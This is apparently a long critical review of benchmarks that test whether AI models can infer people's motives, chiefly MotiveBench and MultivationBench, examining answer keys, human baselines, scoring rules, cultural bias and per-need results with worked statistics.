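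Mixing up the two measures can cause confusion when comparing results. *Social-R1* gives GPT-4o 93.0% on MotiveBench, and *HumanLLM* gives a slightly later version of the same model 81.7%. The model changed little between versions, if at all, but *Social-R1* apparently counts single questions, while *HumanLLM* counts whole scenarios.

### How often a person sides with the majority

Yong and colleagues report how many annotators agreed on each question, so readers can estimate how often an average annotator gave the majority's answer.

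| Largest group that agreed | Number of questions | Share of annotators in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 495 | 80% to 100% |
| Three | 94 | 60% |
| Two or fewer | 11 | 40% at most |

If exactly four people agreed on all 495 questions in the top row, the average annotator sided with the majority on about 76% of questions:

0.825 × 0.8 + 0.157 × 0.6 + 0.018 × 0.4 ≈ 0.76

If all five annotators agreed on every one of them, the figure would rise to about 93%. The true value should be between the two. This assumes that agreeing means giving the most points to the same option, that each annotator had one clear favourite, and that the published percentages cover all 600 questions.

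Yong and colleagues also compared the points that pairs of annotators gave. The correlations ranged from 0.692 to 0.868, where 1 would mean that the points rose and fell together exactly. If annotators usually gave all six points to one option, these figures narrow the range. Two such annotators have a correlation of 1 on a question where they choose the same option and −0.2 where they choose different ones, so over many questions

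correlation = 1.2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 0.2

Pairs would then have agreed on 74% to 89% of the questions they shared, so the average annotator would have agreed with the majority at least 85% of the time. But this calculation fails if annotators often split their points. If one person gives four points to option A and two to option B, and another does the reverse, their scores still have a correlation of 0.71 even though their favourites differ.

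The range of 76% to 93% also slightly overstates the annotators' agreement with the consensus, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. When five people split three to two, leaving out one of the three produces a tie. If all 94 questions in the middle row split this way, and a tie counts as half an agreement, an average annotator matches the other four on about 71% to 87% of questions. That range is the fairer comparison with GPT-4o's 93%, because GPT-4o had no vote in the consensus.

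*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five labels per item on whether a text or picture supports a statement. Its findings about disagreement remained stable when it recalculated them with each of the five votes left out in turn. The same check on MotiveBench would show how many correct answers depend on one person's vote.

### Whether GPT-4o falls short of people

Yong and colleagues argue that their correct answers reflect human consensus, so a model's accuracy indicates how humanlike its reasoning is. They conclude that GPT-4o, which scored 80.89%, falls short of human level. That conclusion follows only if people would score higher.

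Nobody has measured an individual person's all-three score, because the researchers let each annotator see only one of the three questions in a scenario. This was a sensible precaution to prevent the questions from giving away one another's answers. The annotators as a group score 100%, but only because their preferences define the answer key.

If an average annotator agrees with the majority on 76% to 93% of single questions, and if success on one question is independent of success on the others, as it nearly was for GPT-4o, the annotator's all-three score would be roughly 44% to 79%. GPT-4o would be slightly above that range. People's successes may cluster more than GPT-4o's did, which would raise their score, and some annotators are presumably better than average. The estimate therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o beats people at this test, but it also doesn't support the claim that it falls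 short of them.

*HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found that 52 had no human baseline. Some tests of social reasoning do have one. Chung and colleagues found that people did much better than every model on MultivationBench, and *Social-R1* reports that human experts scored 89% on its own test of reasoning about other people's minds, while OpenAI's o3 scored 59%.

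Yong and colleagues could reply that an average individual is the wrong standard. Someone who answers 200 questions in eight hours will get tired and make careless choices, but fatigue does not affect a model. The task is also to identify the most popular answer. A model that accurately represented how people think could do this every time, even though no single person always gives that answer. On this view, 100% is a reasonable target and any shortfall is meaningful.

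This is a good reply for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. It is weaker for close questions, because five people are a small sample. Suppose that 60% of people favour one option and 40% another. When a panel of five splits three to two on such a question, there is a 40% chance that the three are on the less popular side. If all 94 questions on which exactly three annotators agreed were like this, the panel would have chosen the less popular answer on about 38 of them. A model that knew what most people think would score only about 94% on the benchmark. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the researchers also judged the answers and mostly agreed with the panel. But it suggests that the highest score a model could get by matching majority opinion is some way below 100%.

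Later results are consistent with such a limit. *Social-R1* reports 94.0% for o3 and 90.9% for GPT-5, against 93.0% for GPT-4o, although both newer models are much stronger at most tasks. Another possible explanation is that their training improved mathematics and programming but did little for judgements about people.

The published scores aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but the annotators' points could be. Yong and colleagues could check whether GPT-4o's mistakes fall mostly on the 105 questions where no more than three annotators agreed. If they do, much of the gap comes from questions that people also disagree on. If GPT-4o often contradicts all five annotators, its judgement differs from theirs, and the claim of a shortfall becomes much stronger. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes another useful measure, the number of people whose combined labels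 would get the same expected score as the model. By that measure, GPT-4o might be as good as one annotator or three.

The scores are still useful for comparing models, since all of them are graded on the same questions, including the close ones, against the same key. GPT-4o's answers differ from the consensus on about 7% of questions, and Yong and colleagues examined some of these to see how its reasoning goes wrong.

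### Thanking the staff or telling other parents

One of the questions GPT-4o got wrong is about Yara, a new mother whose baby girl has a history of allergies. Yara recently ate at a café that listed its ingredients in detail and cooked in an allergen-safe way, and she was satisfied. She is also active in community groups for managing children's allergies. The question is what she will most likely do next, and why.

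The consensus answer is that she thanks the staff because she appreciates their precautions. GPT-4o chose the answer that she shares her experience with others because she is committed to helping the allergy community. Yong and colleagues think GPT-4o gave too much weight to rational and altruistic motives, read too much into her community work, and missed the simple emotional response of gratitude.

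This reasoning has some merit, since thanking someone takes a few seconds and people often do what is easy and immediate before anything that takes planning. But the text offers at least as much support for GPT-4o's answer. Yara "recently dined" at the café, which suggests that the meal is over and the time to thank the staff has passed. Her community groups are the most specific detail about her in the text, and a parent who has found a safe place to eat would quite naturally mention it there. She could also do both, in which case the question is which she would do first.

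How often people say thank you also varies between languages. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, recorded everyday conversation in eight languages and looked at what happened after someone fulfilled a request. The person who had asked expressed gratitude in only 51 of 928 cases, or 5.5%. The rate was 14.5% among English speakers and zero among speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador that has no conventional way to say thank you. The recordings come from homes and communities and exclude formal and institutional settings, so they don't show that customers rarely thank café staff, and in many places customers routinely do. The researchers' distinction between feeling grateful and saying so still applies in a café. Yara's satisfaction makes gratitude likely, but whether she expresses it to the staff depends partly on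 local custom, and the text doesn't give her location.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defines an error as a label that someone gives for an invalid reason. GPT-4o's reason seems valid, since it comes from the text and explains the behaviour. Predicting that a satisfied customer would leave a negative review, one of the other options, would have been an error on any view, but GPT-4o's actual answer looks more like a minority opinion. The published case gives only the winning option, so we don't know how small that minority was. Two of the five annotators may have preferred sharing the experience, as GPT-4o did.

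The scoring gives no credit for either kind of answer. A fairer rule would use the points the annotators had already distributed. If thanking the staff had received 18 of the 30 points and sharing the experience 12, a model that chose sharing could get two thirds of the credit. SimBench, a benchmark of simulated human behaviour, has models predict the whole spread of answers. Under either method, a model that contradicted all five annotators would still score nothing.

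### Whose consensus it is

Yong and colleagues anticipated the objection that a different group might have given different answers. They recruited annotators from fields including law, chemistry, art, metallurgical engineering, public administration and the translation of minority languages, whose education ranged from undergraduate to PhD level. They conclude from the high agreement among these annotators that a person's background has little or no influence on the answers.

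The agreement is good evidence that the answer key doesn't depend on the annotators' field of study, but it is weak evidence about the effect of characteristics they shared. All had at least some university education, and their average age was 23.7, so most were probably at the start of their working lives. Few are likely to have had a baby with allergies or spent 20 years in one profession. The description of the group covers age, education and field of study but not nationality or culture. With 15 people spread over at least nine fields, even a fairly large effect of background would be hard to detect.

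Research on how people explain behaviour gives some reason to expect cultural differences. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* recounts that psychologists' earlier view, that people everywhere tend to explain actions by personality traits such as laziness, came from studies of Western participants. East Asian participants more often pointed to the situation, such as the demands of a task or social norms. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* describes a comparison of newspaper reports on similar murders. Reporters for a Chinese-language paper put more emphasis on circumstances such as the murderer's isolation, and reporters for *The New York Times* on traits such as an aggressive personality. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* describes an earlier experiment in which students in China tended to use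 external factors to explain why a cartoon fish swam towards or away from a group.

These studies test whether people look for the causes of behaviour inside or outside the person. MotiveBench questions mostly offer a choice between motives, which are all internal, so the effect on the answer key may be small. But some options give more weight to circumstances than others. In the keynote question, the correct answer attributes Dr Carter's preparation to her audience's high standards, while one wrong answer attributes it to her enjoyment of a challenge. Readers who tend to explain behaviour by the situation might prefer the correct answer more strongly than readers who look for traits. Culture can also change within a country, as the finding about young people in mainland China suggests, so annotators in their twenties may not represent even their parents' generation.

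A different bias could affect the behaviour questions and the joint questions, which ask what a character will do. People tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they do, and *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* found this tendency stronger among East Asians than among Westerners. Annotators predicting what Yara will do next may partly be reporting what they would do themselves. If they are similar in age and education, their agreement may reflect their own habits, and a model that correctly predicts a 40-year-old mother's behaviour could be marked wrong.

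There is little direct evidence on how much any of this matters for tests of motives. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) notes that benchmarks about culture often ask models to recognise a ritual or traditional dress, but don't test whether they can infer why someone behaves in a culturally informed way. Researchers could test this fairly easily for MotiveBench by putting a hundred of its questions to older people and to people in several countries, and seeing whether the consensus answers change. The best questions to start with would be the 94 that divided the original annotators.

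## Motives that change as a story unfolds

Each MotiveBench question covers a single moment, but people often change their minds about someone's motive when they learn what happened next. Someone who leaves a party early may seem bored until a friend mentions that the babysitter had called. A model could do well on isolated scenarios and still keep its first explanation regardless of what happened later. MultivationBench therefore uses stories, told in pictures and text, in which a character does several things in a row.

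One story follows Debbie, who is managing a formal dinner. Oliver checks his phone while they are talking, and she ends up sitting alone. She then moves her hand towards a phone, and the question is why. The correct answer is that she is curious and wants new information, which falls under Maslow's cognitive level. Two pictures later she is holding the phone, which shows a photograph of several people. Now the correct answer is that she is looking at family photographs to feel close to her loved ones, which falls under love and belonging.

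Chung and colleagues present this as a case of revising an explanation as evidence accumulates, but the two questions are about different acts, reaching for the phone and looking at the photograph. Curiosity remains the correct answer for why Debbie reached for the phone, even though the photograph suggests that she may have wanted to see her family all along. A model can therefore answer both questions correctly without revising its first answer. To test revision directly, the researchers could show the photograph and then ask again why she reached for the phone.

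### How the stories became questions

The 1,000 stories come from three existing collections. *Sequential Storytelling Image Dataset (SSID)* (Malakan, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) contains five-sentence stories that crowdworkers wrote about sets of five images from public videos. The other two collections use films, and language models wrote their text. For *StoryReasoning Dataset* (Oliveira and Martins de Matos, 2025), a version of Qwen turned sequences of at least five film frames into stories. For *MovieBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a different project from MotiveBench, GPT-4o described the plot of short film clips, and people corrected its descriptions for only six of the 91 films.

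The text that accompanies the pictures may therefore already contain another model's interpretation of the characters. Oliveira and Martins de Matos had Qwen list each character's apparent emotions and purpose in the story before writing it. If the story describes a woman as lonely, a model taking the test doesn't have to work that out from her face.

Grok and Gemini then picked out the main character of each story and listed what that character visibly did. After people had removed the unclear or trivial cases, 4,023 of 4,382 candidate behaviours were left. Each behaviour has four questions, which makes 16,092 in total. Two use Maslow's eight levels and two use Reiss's 16 desires, and for each list the options come in two forms:

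- In a category-definition question, the options are the general definitions of the categories, such as "Desire for approval" for acceptance.
- In a situation-specific question, each option turns one category into a possible reason for this character's act. For Debbie's reach, the safety option is that she wants to make sure nothing urgent or worrying has come up.

Three computer-science graduate students, trained by a researcher with a background in psychology, chose one or more correct categories for each question. In one story, a cowboy leads his friends into a forest while holding the reins of a spare horse. The answer key lists both "love and belonging" and "esteem", because he enjoys his friends' company and is also in charge. Both forms of a question have the same answer key. A model sees the pictures and text up to the behaviour in question and is told to select every motive that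 applies.

### Exact match and F1

When a question can have several correct motives, an answer can be partly right. Exact match gives credit only if the model's set of motives is identical to the set in the key. F1 gives partial credit for overlap:

F1 = 2 × (motives in both sets) ÷ (motives the model chose + motives in the key)

Chung and colleagues calculate this for each question and average the results. For Debbie's reach, where the key contains only the cognitive level, the scores would be as follows:

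| Model's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1 | 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1 |
| Cognitive, safety | 0 | 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67 |
| Cognitive, safety, esteem | 0 | 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight models tested, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, has the highest exact match at 39.2%, but its F1 is only 42.8%. Grok-4.1-Fast has the highest F1 at 55.0%, with an exact match of 31.9%. Phi-4's scores are close together because it usually picks one motive, which is either right or wrong. Grok more often picks the right motive along with others that aren't in the answer key.

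If every answer key had one motive and no model picked more than two, an answer with the correct motive and one extra would earn two thirds of a point. By this rough calculation, Grok's answers would have included the correct motive on about 67% of questions, and Phi-4's on about 45%. Phi-4 is the better choice for someone who wants a single explanation, and Grok for someone who wants a short list that includes the right one.

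Exact match favours models that give only one motive, because the answer key rarely contains more than one. It can also reward a model for choosing common motives. The most frequent Maslow level makes up 36% of the correct labels, so a model that always gave that level would get roughly a third of the Maslow questions exactly right without reading the stories. Gemini-3-Flash scores 33.1% on the category-definition questions for Maslow. The most frequent Reiss desire makes up 24% of the labels, and Phi-4 scores about 28% on the Reiss questions. These exact-match scores are less impressive than a comparison with random guessing would suggest, although the models probably aren't giving the same answer every time.

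Most models add unsupported motives much more often than they miss correct ones. Nemotron-Nano, the weakest model on exact match, added over 31,000 and missed about 7,000. Grok and Gemini added nearly three times as many as they missed. Chung and colleagues think that models fail to discard earlier clues as the story goes on. A simpler explanation for at least part of the imbalance is that the instruction to select everything that applies encourages long answers. Also, when the answer key contains one motive, a model can miss only that one but can add seven or fifteen others.

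### How far models are from people

A separate group of three computer-science graduate students took the same test. The table compares their combined answers with the best model score in each column. These best scores come from four different models.

| Question type | People, exact match | Best model, exact match | People, F1 | Best model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow, category definitions | 70.6% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 63.3% |
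| Maslow, situation-specific | 78.6% | 52.9% | 87.6% | 63.2% |
| Reiss, category definitions | 60.7% | 38.3% | 74.2% | 48.3% |
| Reiss, situation-specific | 63.9% | 30.7% | 72.9% | 46.0% |

People score at least 18 points higher than the models in every comparison. This is much better evidence that models fall short than MotiveBench offers, because the people tested here had not helped decide the answer key.

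The comparison is still somewhat generous to people, because the human score is a majority vote and each model answered alone. Suppose that each of three people is right 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

so a group score of 78.6% could mean that a typical member scored about 70%. By the same calculation, 63.9% for the group on Reiss's desires would mean about 59% for one person. Both figures are still well above the best models' 52.9% and 30.7%. Voting also removes any motive that only one of the three people picked, which is the kind of mistake that costs the models most.

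Other researchers handle human scores differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, requires a brief justification when the human score is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Three graduate students in one subject fall far short of that, and they resemble the three who wrote the answer key, so some of their lead may come from thinking like the annotators. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 26 or 33 points, but a more varied group might well score lower.

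Models and people both do worse with Reiss's finer labels. On situation-specific questions, Grok's F1 falls from 63.2% with Maslow's levels to 45.1% with Reiss's desires, Gemini's from 62.8% to 46.0%, and people's from 87.6% to 72.9%. Chung and colleagues conclude that models can find the broad area of a motive but struggle to separate similar ones. This is true, but people's scores fall almost as much, which means much of the drop comes from having twice as many options, some of them similar, such as acceptance and social contact.

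People also do better when the options describe the situation, at least on exact match. Phi-4 and Gemini improve on the Maslow questions, but the exact match of OpenAI's o4-mini falls from 44.1% to 24.7%. Chung and colleagues take such falls as a sign that a model is better at recognising the categories than at applying them to a story. The F1 scores don't fit this explanation well. For o4-mini, F1 barely changes, from 62.6% to 61.1%, so the model seems to find the right motive about as often but add more wrong ones. Situation-specific options may encourage this because each describes a plausible motive for the character, whereas a definition such as "Desire to eat" is easy to rule out.

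### Whether the models use the story

In a small experiment, the most informative in the study, Chung and colleagues asked five models situation-specific questions about 150 behaviours, with and without parts of the earlier story. The current picture, the behaviour and the options stayed the same. Average F1 was 44.8% with the full story, and 44.4%, 44.8% and 44.0% without one, two and three of the earlier pictures and their text. With three missing, Grok's score fell by 3.4 points and Phi-4's rose by 0.9.

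Either the models ignore much of the earlier story, or most questions don't depend on it. Debbie's photograph illustrates the second possibility. Anyone who saw only the picture of a woman at a dinner looking at a photograph of several people might guess that she missed them. Her isolation earlier in the evening makes this more convincing, but a reader doesn't need it to choose the answer. Testing people on the shortened version would separate the two explanations. If their scores fell and the models' did not, the models would be failing to use information that matters. Nobody tried this, so the result doesn't show that models are bad at following a story, but it suggests that the models' scores on MultivationBench mostly reflect how well they read the current scene and what comes just before it.

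The longest stories have more than ten pictures, so removing three often leaves plenty of context. A stronger version of the experiment would remove everything before the current scene and focus on behaviours whose motive differs from the previous one.

The correct Maslow or Reiss labels change in 2,131 of the 3,023 pairs of neighbouring behaviours, or 70%. Chung and colleagues counted how often a model got all four questions right for both behaviours in a pair. The best model, Phi-4, did so for 5.5% of the pairs in which the labels stayed the same, but for only one pair (0.05%) in which they changed. Part of this gap would exist even if changes in motive were no harder to judge, because a model that gets the first behaviour right can repeat its answer when the labels stay the same, but has to make two different correct judgements when they change.

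*Text, pictures and length.* The researchers also gave models only the text, with added captions, or only the pictures. The table shows exact match followed by F1.

| Model | Text and pictures | Text only | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.9% / 55.0% | 30.6% / 54.0% | 23.2% / 37.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.7% / 53.7% | 13.6% / 49.2% | 27.1% / 38.2% |
| Phi-4 | 39.2% / 42.8% | 5.9% / 36.9% | 26.2% / 28.5% |

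Most of the useful information is in the text. Grok does almost as well without the pictures, and every model's F1 is lower without the text. When the pictures are removed, exact match falls sharply for Gemini and Phi-4, while their F1 falls much less. Chung and colleagues suggest that pictures supply the details needed to settle on the right set of motives. But by the rough calculation used for Grok and Phi-4, about 67% of Gemini's text-only answers included the correct motive, compared with 63% of its answers with pictures. Gemini apparently found the right motive about as often from the text alone, but then added others. The pictures may have shown something about Debbie that ruled out the other motives, or they may just have led Gemini to give shorter answers.

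Story length has only a small effect. Most models do slightly better on stories of six to nine pictures than on shorter ones, then slightly worse on stories of ten or more. Gemini's exact-match score, for example, rises from 31.6% to 38.0%, then falls to 37.0%. Scores decline more steadily beyond 13 pictures, but few stories are that long. The shorter stories also come largely from the collection with text by crowdworkers, and the longer ones from films with text by language models, so differences in score could be due to the writing rather than the length.

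Some researchers have asked about change more directly, though more about changes in beliefs and intentions than in motives. For *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote sequences of five linked scenes. Some of their questions are about what a character intends in one scene, and others are about whether, how or why the intention changes between scenes. GPT-4o scored 87.5% on intentions at a single moment, above the 79.0% average of ten graduate students, but only 51.9% on changes, well below the students' 73.8%. This is the pattern one would expect if following a story required an additional skill.

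The pattern doesn't hold for every model. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models on a sample of the same questions. The models' overall scores ranged from 13% to 36%, and one of them, a version of Qwen, scored 7 points higher on questions about changes than on questions about single moments. When they showed a small Llama model some answered questions about the same story, its score rose from 19.7% to 32.6%, so its difficulty may have been partly with the task format.

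*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) examines what models remember of a person's earlier state of mind. In one of its conversations, Alex wants a restaurant table for the same day and then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Six models were right 63.9% of the time about what a person believed, wanted or intended after such a change, but only 27.7% of the time about what the person had thought before it. Guessing would give 25%.

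The unsupported motives that models add seem more likely to come from the current scene, and from being asked to select everything that applies, than from earlier clues. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues used, models favoured the latest information over what came before. In the experiment with the shortened stories, removing earlier scenes made little difference. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow changes better.

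### Getting a whole story right

Chung and colleagues also counted the stories in which a model answered every question exactly right. Phi-4 did best, with eight stories out of 1,000 (0.8%). Gemini had five and Grok had two. The researchers conclude that models rarely track a character's motives correctly through a whole story.

An average story has four behaviours and so 16 questions, and a single extra motive in any answer is enough to fail. The study gives no human score for whole stories. The human scores on the four question types allow a rough estimate if mistakes are independent:

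0.706 × 0.786 × 0.607 × 0.639 ≈ 0.215

People would then get all four questions right for about 21.5% of behaviours, and for four behaviours in a row

0.215⁴ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2% of stories. That is lower than Phi-4's score, although people did far better than Phi-4 on every type of question.

The estimate is certainly too low. Stories vary in length, and 26 of them contain only one behaviour. At 21.5%, people would get five or six of those fully right, which alone is more than 0.5% of all stories. Mistakes are also not independent, because both forms of a question have the same answer key and neighbouring behaviours sometimes share a motive. Someone who understands a character will therefore tend to get several answers right together. This effect can be large. The same calculation with Phi-4's scores predicts one fully correct story in about six million, but Phi-4 got eight in a thousand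 fully right.

If people always got the four questions about a behaviour right or wrong together, they would complete about 14% of average-length stories (0.607⁴), limited by their accuracy on the hardest question type. The true figure could be between about 1% and 14%, or higher if some stories are much easier than others. A score of 0.8% would be close to human performance if the true figure is near 1%, but a serious failure if it is near 14%. The researchers could calculate the true figure from the three students' existing answers.

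Less strict measures are easier to interpret. When Chung and colleagues averaged exact match within each story, the models scored between 8.7% and 38.5%, almost the same as their scores on single questions. When they required correct answers throughout a story only on the category-definition questions about Maslow's levels, the best model, Llama-4-Maverick, succeeded in 15.8% of stories. If people's mistakes were independent, they would succeed on an average story about 25% of the time. The models are still behind on this measure, but their results do not suggest that they almost never follow a story.

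### Models that helped to build the test

Grok and Gemini chose the behaviours, wrote the situation-specific options and reviewed each other's work, and a version of Grok made the final selection. Both then took the test, scoring on average 5.9 points higher than the other models on exact match and 9.4 points higher on F1. They may simply be better models, so Chung and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of favouritism. Grok and Gemini had not written the category definitions, so if familiar wording helped them, their advantage should be larger on the situation-specific questions.

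It wasn't. They gained 0.8 points more than the other models on exact match, which could easily be chance, and 2.0 points less on F1. This is evidence against a large effect of wording, but the average combines two opposite results. On the Maslow questions, Gemini's exact match rises by about 10 points when the options are situation-specific, and Grok's falls by about 11. With only two such models, a moderate bias in favour of one of them would be hard to detect.

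The check also can't detect an advantage that applies to both forms of a question. Grok and Gemini chose which of a character's actions to ask about, and they may have chosen ones that were easy for them to interpret. That would also raise their scores on the category definitions, so comparing the two forms wouldn't reveal the advantage. To detect it, people would have to choose the actions for a sample of the stories and see whether the two models kept their lead.

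Any bias is probably modest. People chose the correct labels, which removes the main source of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured. No model graded the answers, so the extra bias that Xu and colleagues found when models also did the grading can't arise. Any bias matters most for the ranking by F1, where Grok leads and Gemini is second, less than a point ahead of o4-mini. It can't explain why people did better than all eight models, since any advantage for Grok and Gemini would have made that gap look smaller.

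## Which needs models handle worst

A model can do well overall and still be poor at recognising one kind of motive. To check for this, Yong and colleagues scored ten models on each of Maslow's five levels in MotiveBench. They conclude that models have particular trouble with love and belonging. Chung and colleagues did a similar analysis for MultivationBench and found other weaknesses, including self-actualisation, on which models do fairly well in MotiveBench.

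### Belonging and esteem in MotiveBench

The ten models come from five model families, two from each, and all date from 2024. The table gives their all-three scores in percentages.

| Model | Physiological | Safety | Love and belonging | Esteem | Self-actualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.0 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 84.3 | 82.5 | 69.9 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
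| Llama 3.1-8B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.7 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.3 | 86.5 | 76.2 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 80.7 | 80.6 | 64.8 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 76.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 69.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 64.4 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| Average | 78.9 | 77.0 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 76.5 |

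Love and belonging has the lowest average score, and seven of the ten models score lowest on it. The other three, Llama 3.1-8B and both Phi models, score lowest on esteem, which has an average less than two points higher. Every model's two lowest scores are on belonging and esteem.

All-three scores make the differences look larger than they are on single questions. If success on one question is independent of success on the others, as it nearly was for GPT-4o, then an all-three score of 68.3% corresponds to about 88% of single questions:

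0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.68

By the same calculation, the physiological average of 78.9% implies that an average model would get about 92% of single questions on physiological needs right, compared with about 88% on belonging. Yong and colleagues write that models "perform poorly" on belonging, which seems too strong for that level of accuracy.

### How firm the ranking is

The 200 scenarios are spread unevenly over the levels. A chart in Yong and colleagues' published version gives the shares, from which the number of scenarios follows. The number matters because a score based on few scenarios could easily have come out differently with another set of the same kind. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a model that gets a share p of n scenarios right, it is about

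√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Need level | Share of scenarios | Number | Standard error of one model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 7% | 14 | 11 points |
| Safety | 18.5% | 37 | 7 points |
| Love and belonging | 32.5% | 65 | 6 points |
| Esteem | 23% | 46 | 7 points |
| Self-actualisation | 19% | 38 | 7 points |

The standard errors in the table are calculated as if a model scored close to the average for the level and got each scenario entirely right or entirely wrong. The published scores average over six orderings of the options, so the true standard errors are probably a little smaller.

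The data can't show whether belonging or esteem is harder. The average difference in scores is 1.8 points, but for a single model the difference has a standard error of about 9 points. To establish a difference that small for one model, MotiveBench would need more than 5,000 scenarios at each level.

All ten models answered the same questions, so their results are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be. If the 46 esteem scenarios happen to be slightly easier than esteem scenarios in general, every model's esteem score is raised. Even if the results were independent and the two needs were equally hard, at least seven of the ten models would score lower on belonging than on esteem about 17% of the time.

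The physiological scores are the least reliable. Qwen2.5-32B beats Qwen2.5-72B by nearly 12 points there, although the 72B model is more than twice as large. But with only 14 scenarios, that gap amounts to fewer than two scenarios, too few to conclude that the larger model understands physiological needs less well.

The level scores also don't match the overall scores. Llama 3.1-8B scores between 61.1% and 76.0% on the five levels but only 58.25% overall. An average can't be lower than every number in it, so the level scores can't be a simple breakdown of the overall score. Qwen2.5-32B's level scores, weighted by the number of scenarios, average 81.3%, but its reported overall score is 78.0%. For the 72B model, the same calculation gives 77.8%, against a reported 78.6%. The smaller Qwen model is therefore more than three points ahead on the level scores but slightly behind on the overall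 scores.

Yong and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. They may have scored Persona-Hub, Amazon and blog scenarios separately at each level and combined the three results, which would give a few scenarios a lot of weight. Or the two sets of scores may come from different stages of the work. The published version gives GPT-4o's overall score as 81.08% in the text and 80.89% in the table, so at least one figure seems to be left over from an earlier calculation.

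The evidence is stronger for a gap between the social levels and the rest. The models averaged about 69% on the 111 scenarios for belonging and esteem, and about 77% on the 89 scenarios for the other three levels. For one model, a gap of 8 points would be weak evidence because it is little more than one standard error. But all ten models, from five developers, scored lower on belonging and esteem, so these 111 scenarios are clearly harder for models of this generation. It is less certain that belonging and esteem are harder in general, since other writers might have produced easier questions about the same needs.

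### Why questions about relationships might be harder

Yong and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores on belonging but test neither. The first is that models imitate the language of care well enough to seem to understand, but don't reason about what causes people's feelings. The second is that texts often leave the need for love and belonging implicit or ambiguous, because it mainly involves inner processes, and that models have seen too few real cases from social psychology to make up for this.

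To support the first, they cite a study in which Replika, a companion chatbot, reduced suicidal thoughts for 3% of its users. This is evidence that a model can comfort people, but it doesn't show whether the model understands why they need comfort. The explanation is also too broad. If models lacked causal understanding of motives, one would expect them to do badly on self-actualisation as well, but their average there is 8 points higher than on belonging.

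A better test would change the cause and keep the behaviour the same. In one MotiveBench scenario, Harry is lonely in a new city and invites a bartender to a wedding. The text could instead say that a former boss who always mocked him for being single will be there. Esteem would then explain the invitation better than belonging. A model that had only learned to associate weddings and friendly conversation with belonging would give the same answer to both versions.

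*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) did something similar for emotions. Its stories follow the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other, and are set in a game show, a business deal or a relationship. The stories vary in what the two people did, whether the main character thought it fair, and whom the character held responsible. For each of the 432 resulting versions, a model had to choose the character's most likely emotion from anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret and relief.

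The four models chose the expected emotion 52% to 58% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. Gemma 7B did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. Some of the models, especially Gemma, gave high ratings for anger whenever the story mentioned unfairness, whatever the two people had done, and who was responsible made little difference. When given the emotion and asked what had happened, the models tended to connect anger, disappointment and regret with the same outcome, in which the character cooperates and the other person doesn't.

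Models would probably behave this way if they imitated which words go together without much understanding of how situations cause feelings. But the evidence is indirect. Three of the models are small, and the stories are mostly about broken agreements, not loneliness or friendship. The expected emotions come from psychological theory, not from people's answers, so the 58% figure doesn't measure how far the models are from human judgement. For example, someone whose partner has betrayed them may well be both angry and disappointed. Comparing the relationship stories with the business ones would show whether the models have more trouble with close relationships.

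Comparing the wording of explanations can't rule out imitation either. *CAREBench* (2026) collected explanations from people and models of how someone judges a situation, including how much control that person has over it, and measured how closely the wording matched reference texts. On a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, people scored 0.188 for explanations about control, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.180 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.167. EmoLlama, a version of Llama trained on emotion tasks, scored 0.208, but matching the expected wording better than people do doesn't necessarily mean that it understood more than they did. The imitation explanation is therefore hard to test without changing the situation itself.

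The explanation that texts leave belonging implicit also has problems. Self-actualisation is at least as inward as belonging. The scenario about Harry states that he has recently moved and feels increasingly isolated, which is about as explicit as a motive can be without giving away the answer. A shortage of examples seems unlikely, because novels, letters and advice columns are full of people who say they are lonely or want to be accepted. Models may lack case studies from social psychology, but it isn't obvious that they need them.

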